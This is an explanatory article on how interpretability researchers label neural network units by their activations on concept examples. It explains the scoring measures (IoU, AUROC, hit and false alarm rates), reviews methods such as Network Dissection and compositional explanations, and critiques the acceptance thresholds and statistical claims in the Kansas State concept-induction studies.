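# Labelling neural network features by their activations on concept examples

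## How activations on examples become a label

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights in those layers, and nobody decides in advance what each part should respond to. To find out what a trained network has learned to pick out, researchers therefore examine its parts one at a time and try to give each an understandable name, such as "crosswalk" or "skyscraper". They often do this by running many inputs through the network, recording how strongly the part responds to each, and looking for a concept that is present where the response is strong and absent where it is weak.

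A *unit* is any part of a network that gives one number, called its *activation*, for each input, each pixel of an image or each token (one of the word fragments into which language models split text). The simplest unit is a single neuron. In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, a unit is often a channel, which applies one small filter across the image to produce a map of activations. Researchers who need one number per image take the map's average or maximum. A unit can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of neurons, or a *sparse autoencoder feature*. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries out of many, and each entry is a feature. Researchers hope that features match single concepts more often than neurons do, although Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, warn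 that a feature can still mix several meanings or change its behaviour with context.

People name units so that they can tell what the network has detected. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, mention debugging and safety-critical systems as settings where this matters. A wrong name can do harm in the same settings. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a chest X-ray model whose pneumonia predictions people trace to a unit for "lung opacity", when the unit responds to markings specific to one hospital. A clinician who trusts the name may treat the patient wrongly.

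### The procedure

Most published methods follow the same steps and differ in how they fill them in.

1. **Choose a probing set**, which is the full collection of inputs on which to record the unit. It may be the network's own training or validation data, or a collection annotated for the purpose. A concept that appears nowhere in it cannot become a label.
2. **Record the unit's activation** on every input. For 10,000 images this gives a list of 10,000 numbers.
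3. **Record where each candidate concept is present.** This gives a second list for each candidate, usually of ones and zeros. The inputs marked one are the *concept examples* and the rest are the *non-examples*. The marks can come from human annotators or from another model's guesses. Some researchers generate new inputs from a prompt and let the prompt serve as the mark.
4. **Compute a similarity score** between the list of activations and each candidate's list.
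5. **Keep the candidate with the best score.**
6. **Accept it as the label only if its score passes a set minimum**, the *acceptance threshold*.

Yan and colleagues write steps 4 and 5 as a single formula, in which the label for a unit *f* is the concept *c* in a candidate set *C* that maximises sim(*f*, *c*), a similarity computed from the probing set. They point out that this is roughly the reverse of machine learning, where training searches for a network that matches a fixed human concept. Labelling instead searches for a concept that matches a fixed unit.

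Which label scores best also depends heavily on the rule for which candidates are allowed. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) include candidates that combine simple concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and they can require each candidate to cover a minimum share of the probing set. For one unit of an image classifier, the search returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images. With a minimum of 0.5%, the best label was recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups. With a minimum of 1%, it was a much broader formula built on public transport and motor vehicles, and its score was clearly lower.

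Dalal and colleagues do the middle steps differently. They split images into those that activate the neuron and those that do not, then give both sets to a logical reasoner with a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The reasoner searches for a class description that fits the first set and excludes the second. The description's score, which they call coverage, is the share of images that either fit the description and activate the neuron or do neither. This method is attractive because nobody has to draw up a short list of candidates by hand.

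Step 5 always produces a top candidate, even for a unit that responds to nothing a person could name, which is why step 6 exists. Step 6 works best on new data, because the top candidate out of a thousand scores highly partly by luck. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) therefore advise, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, testing a label on inputs that weren't used to find it.

### The activation cut-off and the acceptance threshold

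This procedure uses two different minimums. The *activation cut-off* is the activation value above which a unit counts as active on a single input. The *acceptance threshold* is the score a proposed label must reach to be accepted. Moving the activation cut-off changes which inputs count as responses, and so changes every score that depends on that yes-or-no answer, while moving the acceptance threshold changes only how many units receive a label.

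Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, an early and influential method for image networks, used one threshold for activation and another for accepting a label. A unit counted as active wherever in the images its activation was in its own top 0.5%, and a label counted if its overlap score exceeded 0.04. The two thresholds are easier to confuse in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), because both are 80%. A neuron counts as active if it reaches 80% of its maximum activation, and a label passes if the neuron is active on at least 80% of the images retrieved for it. Neuron 1 had a maximum of 10.90, so its activation cut-off was 8.72. It reached that value on 165 of the images returned by a search for "cross_walk", or 88.7%, so the label passed. The paper calls both figures "ad-hoc values".

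That rule doesn't take into account how the neuron behaves on other images. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) still accepts labels using a threshold of 80% of target images, and confirms 32 of 64 neurons that way, but it also reports how often each neuron is active on other images. One neuron was labelled "snowy mountain" because it was active on 95% of snowy-mountain images, but it was also active on 53% of other images.

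The activation cut-off can be set in several ways. Zero is a natural choice for sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs, and *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) uses it. That paper then infers the name from only the ten strongest inputs, so the many weaker activations don't affect the name. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) counts only activations in the extreme upper tail, with a separate cut-off for each concept, either tuned or set to keep a fixed share of tokens.

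A lower cut-off catches more examples of the concept, but also more examples of everything else. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) give figures for a neuron labelled "buffet". With the cut-off at zero, the neuron was active on 83.6% of buffet images and 32.7% of images without a buffet. The second figure fell to 12.4% with the cut-off at 20% of the neuron's maximum activation, and to 0.8% at 60%. The 83.6% and 0.8% come from different cut-offs, so together they don't describe the neuron's performance at any single cut-off.

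### From a unit to a concept, or from a concept to a unit

The steps above start from a unit and search for a concept. It is also possible to start from a concept, perhaps because someone wants to monitor it, and search for the unit that tracks it best. Helff and colleagues do this for sparse autoencoder features in language models. They use text in which each token is marked as belonging or not belonging to the concept, say "bridge". For every feature, they compute the mean activation on bridge tokens and subtract the mean activation on all other tokens. The feature with the largest difference becomes the bridge feature. They then choose the activation cut-off that maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bridge tokens at or above the cut-off and the share of other tokens below it.

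The two searches can disagree. The feature that best detects bridges may respond even more reliably to something wider or narrower, so "bridge" may not be its best name. Features and concepts also do not match one to one. In the tables of the error-margin paper by Dalal and colleagues, three neurons each respond to more than 94% of skyscraper images, and one of them also appears under "building". For concepts that no single feature captures, Helff and colleagues offer a weighted set of features or a small decision tree over features.

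A search that starts from a concept also always returns a best-matching unit, possibly from among thousands, so it needs an acceptance threshold just as much. Picking the unit with the largest difference and then the best cut-off makes the match look as good as the data allow, without checking whether it is good enough.

### The scores

An activation cut-off sorts inputs into four groups, according to whether the unit is active and whether the input shows the concept. Suppose a probing set has 10,000 inputs, of which 200 show the concept. The unit is active on 300 inputs, including 150 of those 200.

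| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Unit inactive | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Six quantities follow directly from the counts.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all inputs that show the concept | 200 / 10,000 = 0.02 |
| Hit rate | Share of concept examples on which the unit is active | 150 / 200 = 0.75 |
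| False alarm rate | Share of non-examples on which the unit is active | 150 / 9,800 = 0.015 |
| Label precision | Share of the inputs activating the unit that show the concept | 150 / 300 = 0.50 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | Cases with both unit and concept, divided by cases with at least one | 150 / 350 = 0.43 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of hit rate and label precision | 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.60 |

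The same 150 inputs make the false alarm rate here look excellent and the label precision mediocre, because the two measures have different denominators. Non-examples are so numerous that even 1.5% of them equals the number of hits. Label precision therefore depends heavily on the base rate. With the same hit rate and false alarm rate, it rises to 0.98 if half the inputs in the probing set show the concept, and drops to 0.09 if only 0.2% do. Anyone who reports label precision from a specially assembled set of examples should state the base rate, because the figure will not carry over to ordinary data.

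IoU and F1 both penalise misses and false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank candidate labels in the same order. Their values differ, however, so acceptance thresholds must be converted between them. A minimum IoU of 0.04 is equivalent to a minimum F1 of 0.077.

The remaining two scores need no activation cut-off because they use the order of the activations. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random concept example activates the unit more than a random non-example. Bykov and colleagues compute it by comparing every concept example with every non-example and calculating the share of pairs in which the concept example has the higher activation. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The four boxes give only a range for AUROC. The example has 200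 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs. In 74% of them, the concept example is active and the non-example is not, so the concept example certainly has the higher activation. In 0.4%, the reverse holds. In the rest, both activations are on the same side of the cut-off, so either could be higher. AUROC for this unit could therefore be anything from 0.74 to just above 0.99.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of label precision against hit rate as the activation cut-off moves from high to low. A unit whose activations are unrelated to the concept gets an AUPRC close to the concept's base rate, here 0.02, so such a unit scores much lower on a rare concept than on a common one. Finding out which of these scores to trust requires units whose function is already known.

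### "Precision" and "recall" change places

Papers use "precision" and "recall" in opposite senses. Oikarinen and colleagues call label precision "recall" and the hit rate "precision", while Dalal, Hitzler and their co-authors at Kansas State University call the hit rate "recall". Both usages fit the standard definition of recall, the share of true cases that a prediction catches, but they differ on what counts as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it. The Kansas State group treats the concept as the truth and the unit as its detector. Yan and colleagues, the same three people who wrote the first paper, also treat the unit as the detector, so their "recall" is the hit rate.

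The reversal also applies to AUROC and AUPRC. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls the scores defined in this section "Inverse AUC" and "Inverse AUPRC", and uses the plain names for the versions that predict the unit from the concept. Its verdict on "AUPRC" therefore doesn't apply to the AUPRC defined above.

A more serious mistake is to confuse the false alarm rate with the share of activations that are wrong. Dalal and colleagues measure the false alarm rate in their error-margin paper, where the buffet neuron, at 20% of its maximum, was active on 12.4% of images without a buffet. They conclude that when the neuron is active, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This does not follow, because the share of wrong detections is one minus label precision, which depends on how common buffets are. If one image in a hundred showed a buffet and the neuron detected every one,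 10,000 images would give 100 correct detections and about 1,225 false ones, so more than nine detections in ten would be wrong.

### The scope of a label

A label reached in this way describes which inputs make the unit active and which do not, at least among inputs like those in the probing set. Oikarinen and colleagues call this an input-based explanation and contrast it with an output-based one, which describes how the network's output changes when the unit's activation changes. They think an ideal account of a unit would cover both, possibly with a different description for each. A unit can track a concept closely while the later layers make little use of it. Recording activations on examples cannot show this, so researchers have to change the unit's activation and observe the output.

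Before the clinician with the X-ray model can rely on "lung opacity" as the reason for a pneumonia prediction, the unit must respond to lung opacity itself, rather than to a hospital marking that tends to appear with it in the data, and the prediction must depend on the unit. A high IoU gives no evidence that the prediction depends on the unit. It is also imperfect evidence that the unit responds to opacity, because a unit responding to a marking that nearly always accompanies the opacity would score nearly as well.

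## Labels from annotated image collections

The labelling procedure needs a record of where each concept is present. By 2017, several research groups had published such records for photographs, in collections with the objects outlined. Bau and colleagues built Network Dissection on these collections, and many later methods kept its structure and changed one step.

### Network Dissection step by step

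The probing set is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which merges five earlier collections. It holds about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Objects, parts and materials are labelled pixel by pixel, whereas a scene or texture label covers the whole image. Software gives every pixel one of eleven colour names. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Each object concept appears in 491 images on average and each scene concept in 38. Bau and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than ten example images.

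For a unit *k*, the method then runs as follows.

1. **Record the activation map** for every image. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, one of the networks they tested, this is a grid of 14 × 14 numbers for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.
2. **Set the activation cut-off** *T* so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of all grid positions in all images.
3. **Stretch each map to the size of the image.** Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps between grid values by blending the neighbouring ones. The pixels at or above *T* form the unit's mask, *M*(x).
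4. **Compare that mask with every concept's mask**, *L*(x), using IoU = Σ|*M*(x) ∩ *L*(x)| / Σ|*M*(x) ∪ *L*(x)|. The sums run over all images that carry at least one label of the same kind as the concept.
5. **Keep the concept with the highest IoU**, and accept it if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

Since the sums come before the division, a bus that fills a photograph counts for more than many distant ones.

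### How many units received labels

Bau and colleagues applied the method to four families of image network: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. Some of the networks had been trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet collection, and others to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, in the Places collection. They summarised each layer by its number of *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts assigned as labels to at least one unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, added a fifth family, DenseNet. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on Places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects and detecting them helps a network recognise the scene.

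Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, counted the concepts matched by units in a VGG-16 trained on Places. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25). These figures are not comparable with those of 2017 because the 2020 work set the activation cut-off at the top 1% and took its concept masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically.

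Many units share a label, so there are more labelled units than unique detectors. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) lists the units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus": 7 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 trained on Places, 17 in one layer of GoogLeNet trained on Places, and 25 in the same layer of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet.

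Bau and colleagues also used the counts to test whether single units match concepts better than random combinations of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all of them. The rotated layer contains the same information but had 80% fewer unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the upper layers of a similar network on rotated and unrotated versions and got nearly the same accuracy, 51.7% and 51.9%. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual units, even though the network could do its task about as well without this alignment.

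### The dispute over 0.04

Neither 2017 paper explains why the acceptance threshold is 0.04. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls it surprisingly low and notes that even the best units shown reach an IoU of only about 0.30. He adds that in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass 0.04 for any concept, while up to 37 units share the label "airplane". He concludes that the evidence that single units store concepts is very weak.

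The threshold was meant for comparing networks. Bau and colleagues state that other thresholds change the number of labelled units but not the order of the networks. If that is right, an arbitrary threshold does little harm to the comparison, provided that it is the same for every network. The rotation experiment is the safest case, because the images and the number of units also stay the same. The ranking of architectures is less secure because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, counting unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first instead of ResNet.

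None of this justifies 0.04 as a standard for naming an individual unit. The meaning of an IoU of 0.04 depends on the concept's size, because the activation cut-off fixes the unit's active area at about 0.5% of all pixels. IoU cannot exceed the smaller of the unit's and the concept's areas divided by the larger. One can also calculate the IoU to expect from a unit whose active pixels are unrelated to the concept.

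| Concept's share of all pixels | Highest possible IoU | Expected IoU if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 |

Two things follow. The threshold is at least eight times what an unrelated unit would be expected to score on any one concept, so 0.04 is less lax than it sounds. But it is also far stricter for some concepts than for others. When the concept covers 0.5% of pixels, a unit can pass with only 7.7% of its active pixels on the concept. When the concept covers 12.5%, every active pixel has to be on it, and a still larger concept can't pass at all. (The figures are approximate, since the sums leave out some images and interpolation slightly changes the active area.)

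The coarseness of the maps lowers IoU further. Each cell of a 14 × 14 grid covers 16 × 16 pixels, and the top 0.5% of positions amounts to about one cell per image. Stretched to full size, the active area is a soft-edged patch that cannot follow the outline of an aeroplane's wings. A patch exactly as large as the object and lying half on it has an IoU of 0.33, although anyone looking at the picture would say that the unit had found the object. Zhou and colleagues mention that the stretched maps may also be misaligned with the image by a few pixels. Even the segmentation model in the 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues, which is built to outline objects, has a mean IoU of only 0.234 on them, so Freiesleben's 0.30 should not be read as "30% correct". The model's figure is an average over hundreds of object classes, while Freiesleben's comes from the best units, so the units are not as good as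 the model.

A unit with a low IoU can still be useful for detecting which images contain a concept. Unit 150 of VGG-16 had an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane". The 2020 paper reports a test of this unit on ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training. An image was classified as an airplane if the highest value in the unit's activation map exceeded 23.4. This rule separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

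Zhou and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. They showed raters 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Even in the last layer, raters accepted only 39% of labels for texture units. The test excluded units for which people had found no valid description, and it used only the strongest activations. The results are grouped by layer and by kind of concept, not by IoU, so they can't be used to determine the IoU at which people begin to find labels convincing.

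### Labelled units as object detectors

Gale and colleagues asked whether units described as object detectors qualify as detectors by the measures used in signal detection. They tested the "bus" units on 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which showed buses. The table shows five of the 49 units, and its hit rates and false alarm rates count any activation above zero as a detection.

| Unit | IoU for "bus" | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Buses among the 100 strongest images |
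|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Places), unit 20 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |
| VGG-16 (Places), unit 131 | 0.04 | 93.7% | 22.3% | 8 |
| GoogLeNet (Places), unit 824 | 0.17 | 100% | 91.4% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet), unit 494 | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet), unit 582 | 0.08 | 100% | 83.4% | 58 |

The false alarm rates are high, but they use a cut-off of zero, which is a harsh test for labels that Network Dissection assigned from the top 0.5% of activations. The last column gives a fairer test. If unit 20 counts as active only on its 100 strongest images, its label precision is 53%, on a set where only 0.3% of images show a bus. Its false alarm rate drops to about 0.05%, but its hit rate also drops, to 18%. The unit is clearly related to buses, but no cut-off makes it a good detector of them.

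Unit 494 is a more serious problem for Network Dissection. It had the highest IoU for "bus" in its layer, but none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly showed a bus. Unit 582 had a lower IoU, yet more than half of the images that activated it most strongly showed buses. A high IoU on Broden therefore did not guarantee that the label would describe the unit's strongest responses on another collection.

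The same team compared several measures of selectivity on 5,210 units of AlexNet, using about 720,000 images that the network had classified correctly. Two of the measures, both from earlier work, made the units look highly selective.

- *Precision among the strongest images* is the share of a unit's 60 strongest images that belong to one class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if this exceeded 0.75.
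- *Class-conditional mean activation selectivity* compares the mean activation on a class, μ₁, with the mean on everything else, μ₀, as (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀).

One unit scored 0.98 and 0.92 on these measures for monarch butterflies. The first score means that 59 of its 60 strongest images were monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so the hit rate at that cut-off was only 5%, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. The second measure can be even more misleading, because a unit that activates on only one image in the collection gets a perfect score for that image's class.

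Gale and colleagues preferred *maximum informedness*, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate at the cut-off that makes the difference largest. The best unit, another monarch unit, reached 0.91. They report that over 99% of the images above its cut-off were not monarchs, and call this the "false alarm rate", although it is one minus label precision. Their own counts imply a slightly lower figure, though the conclusion is much the same. A score of 0.91 allows a false alarm rate of at most 9%, or about 65,000 images, so non-monarchs could make up at most 98% of the images above the cut-off.

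They conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that this depends on what "detector" should mean. Only about one image in 580 was a monarch butterfly. At such a low base rate, a unit can carry a great deal of information about monarchs and still be active mostly on other images. But the same base rate applies to someone who sees the unit become active and wants to know whether a monarch is present. For them, the label "monarch butterfly" would usually be wrong, except at the very highest activations.

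### Logical formulas in place of single concepts

Nearly half of the strongest images for VGG's unit 20 showed something other than a bus, and a one-word label cannot describe them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's cut-off and score but allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The label for unit *n* is the formula *L* that maximises IoU(*n*, *L*). The mask of *L* is made by combining the concept masks pixel by pixel.

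"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of those with every other concept, keeps the best ten again, and repeats this up to a maximum length. The paper applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, with 1,105 basic concepts. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longest formula for that unit covered pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, and reached 0.17.

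Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas for 128 units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination. Of those 88 units, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had a common theme that was not apparent from the words in their formulas. For example, a unit that responded to vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate, had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The last 10 picked out a narrower version of a concept, as in the water example. The other 31% of units responded to at least some unrelated things.

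The rise in IoU is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that allows longer formulas also includes the shorter ones, so its best score cannot be lower. IoU also favours adding concepts. Joining another concept with OR raises the score whenever the unit is active on more than IoU / (1 + IoU) of the newly covered pixels. For a label with an IoU of 0.05, that threshold is 4.8%, so a concept can enter the formula even though the unit is inactive on 95% of the pixels it adds. The threshold is still about ten times the unit's usual rate of activity, so the additions are not random, but many of them may give little information about what the unit detects. The network's accuracy gives better support for the scores, as it tended to be higher on images where units with a higher IoU were active, with a modest correlation of 0.31.

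### Several activation ranges

The formulas still describe only the top 0.5% of activations. Zhou and colleagues had already varied this cut-off between 0.25% and 4% for AlexNet and found that more units received general labels, such as colours, at looser cut-offs. One unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both best matched "brown" at a loose cut-off. This is partly because a looser cut-off enlarges a unit's active area, which can then overlap better with a large concept, and brown covers more of a typical photograph than horses do.

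La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, replaced the single cut-off with several ranges. Their algorithm sorts a unit's non-zero activations into clusters, takes the lowest and highest value in each as a range [τ₁, τ₂], and searches for the best formula for each range. The score is the same IoU, except that a pixel counts as active only if its activation lies inside the range. Each unit therefore gets a set of labels, such as one for weak activations and another for strong ones. In their preliminary experiments, the lowest and highest activations tended to match different categories of label, and the network used several ranges in its decisions, so a label for the top range alone would be incomplete.

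With five ranges, formulas of three concepts and a beam of ten, the simplest implementation of these extra searches takes a hundred times as long as Network Dissection. La Rosa and colleagues reduce the time by making an optimistic estimate of each new formula's IoU. They assume the largest overlap and the smallest total area that the stored measurements allow, so the estimate is never below the true IoU. If the estimate is too low to enter the best ten, the algorithm can skip the formula without calculating its true IoU.

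They also advise against relying on IoU alone, because longer formulas inflate it. The other measures they report include "detection accuracy" and "activation coverage", which are the hit rate and label precision counted in pixels. Reporting both would show whether IoU is low because the unit marks only a small part of each object or because it is mostly active elsewhere.

Beam search can discard a formula that would have led to the best one a few steps later, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the problem of finding the true optimum. Its version of beam search also estimates scores first, then calculates them only for formulas that could still enter the beam. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) still aims to maximise IoU over formulas, but also reports detection accuracy and activation coverage.

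### Labels without outlines

All of these methods need a mask for every concept. *CoSy* (2024) notes that this restricts Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas mainly to convolutional units, which have activation maps that can be compared with the masks. Masks also take a lot of work to draw, and a concept that nobody has outlined cannot become a label. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example.

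INVERT, the method of Bykov and colleagues, needs only a yes-or-no concept label for each image. It reduces the unit's response to one number per image and replaces IoU with AUROC, which needs no activation cut-off. The score no longer counts pixels, so the size of an object in the picture does not limit it, but a unit is also no longer penalised for being active in the wrong part of the right image. A label for a rare concept can also get a high AUROC even when most of the images that strongly activate the unit show something else. This was true of nearly all the images above the best cut-off for Gale's best monarch unit, yet its AUROC must be at least 0.91 because its informedness was 0.91.

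Letting a second network supply the annotations also avoids drawing outlines. The segmentation model of the 2020 paper did this for a fixed list of 1,825 concepts. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, needs no masks or other annotations for the probing images. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can score how well any text fits any image. CLIP scores every probing image against every word in a long list, and the unit receives the word whose scores best match its activations. Anyone can add a concept by typing it into the list.

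La Rosa and colleagues see such methods as a response to the dependence of labels on the annotated collection. The labels still depend on the images, and now also on CLIP. Yan and colleagues have since measured how much the labels from both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect change when the set of images changes. CLIP's errors can also pass into the labels. If CLIP gives an empty runway a high score for "airplane", a unit that responds to runways can be labelled "airplane", and more images of empty runways would make the wrong label look better supported.

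## Labels proposed on one set of images and tested on another

A label that fits the images used to find it may fit other images badly. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University therefore treats each label as a hypothesis and tests it on new images from an image search. Other researchers generate the test images from the label's text. How strongly a passed test supports the label depends on the activation cut-off and on how the unit responds to images of other things. The Kansas State studies include enough data to check both.

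### How neuron 1 came to be labelled "cross_walk"

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* trains ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, to tell apart ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and streets. The trained network classifies 86% of validation images correctly. The paper then looks for labels for the 64 neurons in the network's last hidden layer, using neuron 1 as the worked example.

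The group ran 1,370 images from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with annotated objects, through the network. The positive set contained the images on which neuron 1's activation reached its cut-off of 8.72, and the negative set contained those on which it was at most 2.18, or 20% of its maximum. The group left out the rest. They matched the names of the annotated objects to identical names in their hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia classes. Dalal and colleagues prefer such a large pool because hand-picked candidates risk confirmation bias. The reasoner then searched for a fitting description, a step the group calls concept induction. Its top proposal was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

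Fourteen of the 64 neurons were never active, and the top label for each of the other 50 had a coverage above 0.96. These scores are less impressive than they look because coverage also counts the negative images that a description doesn't fit, and these usually far outnumber the positive ones. With 5 positive images and 995 negative ones, a description that fits no image would score 0.995. A label with nearly perfect coverage can therefore fail completely on new images. The label for neuron 60, "paper_towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 images found for it activated the neuron.

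The group searched Google Images for "cross_walk" and collected 233 images. They used 186 to test the label, which passed with 165 activations, and kept the other 47 for a statistical analysis. Twenty of the 50 labels passed the 80% rule. In the table, the hit rate comes from images found with the label, and the false alarm rate comes from images found with all the other labels.

| Neuron | Confirmed label | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Difference (points) |
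|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table | 88.5% | 16.4% | 72.1 |
| 57 | shower_stall, screen_door | 98.5% | 31.7% | 66.7 |
| 16 | mountain, bushes | 87.0% | 25.0% | 62.1 |
| 1 | cross_walk | 88.7% | 28.9% | 59.8 |
| 51 | road, car | 98.8% | 48.6% | 50.2 |
| 8 | shower_stall, cistern | 100% | 53.2% | 46.8 |
| 22 | skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% | 44.5 |
| 63 | edifice, skyscraper | 92.1% | 48.8% | 43.4 |
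| 3 | night_table | 90.4% | 56.7% | 33.7 |
| 30 | teapot, saucepan | 81.5% | 48.0% | 33.5 |
| 54 | skyscraper | 98.7% | 70.4% | 28.3 |
| 56 | flusher, soap_dish | 90.1% | 63.6% | 26.5 |
| 48 | road | 100% | 73.9% | 26.1 |
| 19 | wardrobe, air_conditioning | 89.1% | 65.0% | 24.1 |
| 49 | footboard, chain | 88.9% | 66.7% | 22.2 |
| 18 | slope | 92.1% | 69.9% | 22.2 |
| 29 | lid, soap_dispenser | 99.2% | 78.6% | 20.7 |
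| 36 | tap, crapper | 89.1% | 70.6% | 18.5 |
| 0 | building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 16.7 |
| 43 | central_reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 10.6 |

Thirteen of the 20 neurons were active on more than half of the images found with other labels, which the rule does not take into account. Neuron 43 was active on 85.0% of these images, so a label taken at random from the study would probably pass for it. "Mountain", the third proposal for this neuron, did pass, with a hit rate of 99.4%, higher than the rate for "central_reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway.

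Both rates contain some error because the group sorted the pictures by search term, not by content. One of the "cross_walk" results shows mostly sky and a sign. Pictures found with "road, car" may well include crosswalks, which would make the false alarm rate of neuron 1 look too high. A search term can also have more than one meaning. The top label for neuron 62, "sideboard", failed with a hit rate of 21%, while its third label, "buffet", passed with 83.6%. The two words can mean the same piece of furniture, so the rates may differ because the search for "buffet" returned tables of food.

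### The cut-off behind the 80% rule

As published in 2023, the rule counts a neuron as active on a test image only if its activation reaches 80% of its maximum. The averages in the same paper are too low for the results to have come from this rule. Under it, 43 of the 47 crosswalk images kept for the statistical analysis (91.5%) would have reached the threshold of 8.72. The mean activation on the 47 images would then be at least 0.915 × 8.72 = 7.98, and the median at least 8.72. The paper reports a mean of 4.17 and a median of 4.13.

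The figures do make sense if the group counted every activation above zero as active. In the statistical analysis, 7 of the 20 neurons were active on fewer than half of the other images, and all 7 have a median activation of 0.00 on those images. The remaining 13 were active on more than half, and all have a median above zero.

The 2024 error-margin paper by Dalal and colleagues lists the same percentages, to three decimal places, under the heading "above 0", and gives much lower rates for higher cut-offs. Neuron 43 was active above zero on 85.0% of images without a central reservation, but it exceeded 20% of its maximum on 58.0% of them, 40% on 19.7%, and 60% on only 2.9%. The 85.0% figure therefore cannot be the share of these images on which the neuron exceeded 80% of its maximum.

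The 80% rule therefore tested whether a neuron had any activation on at least 80% of the images found for its label. This is much easier to pass than the rule as written, which "cross_walk" would have failed on the 47 images. Activations here are never negative, so with a mean of 4.17, at most 4.17 / 8.72 = 48% of them could have reached 8.72. The group chose each label to describe a neuron's strongest activations, but then tested whether it predicted any activation, however weak.

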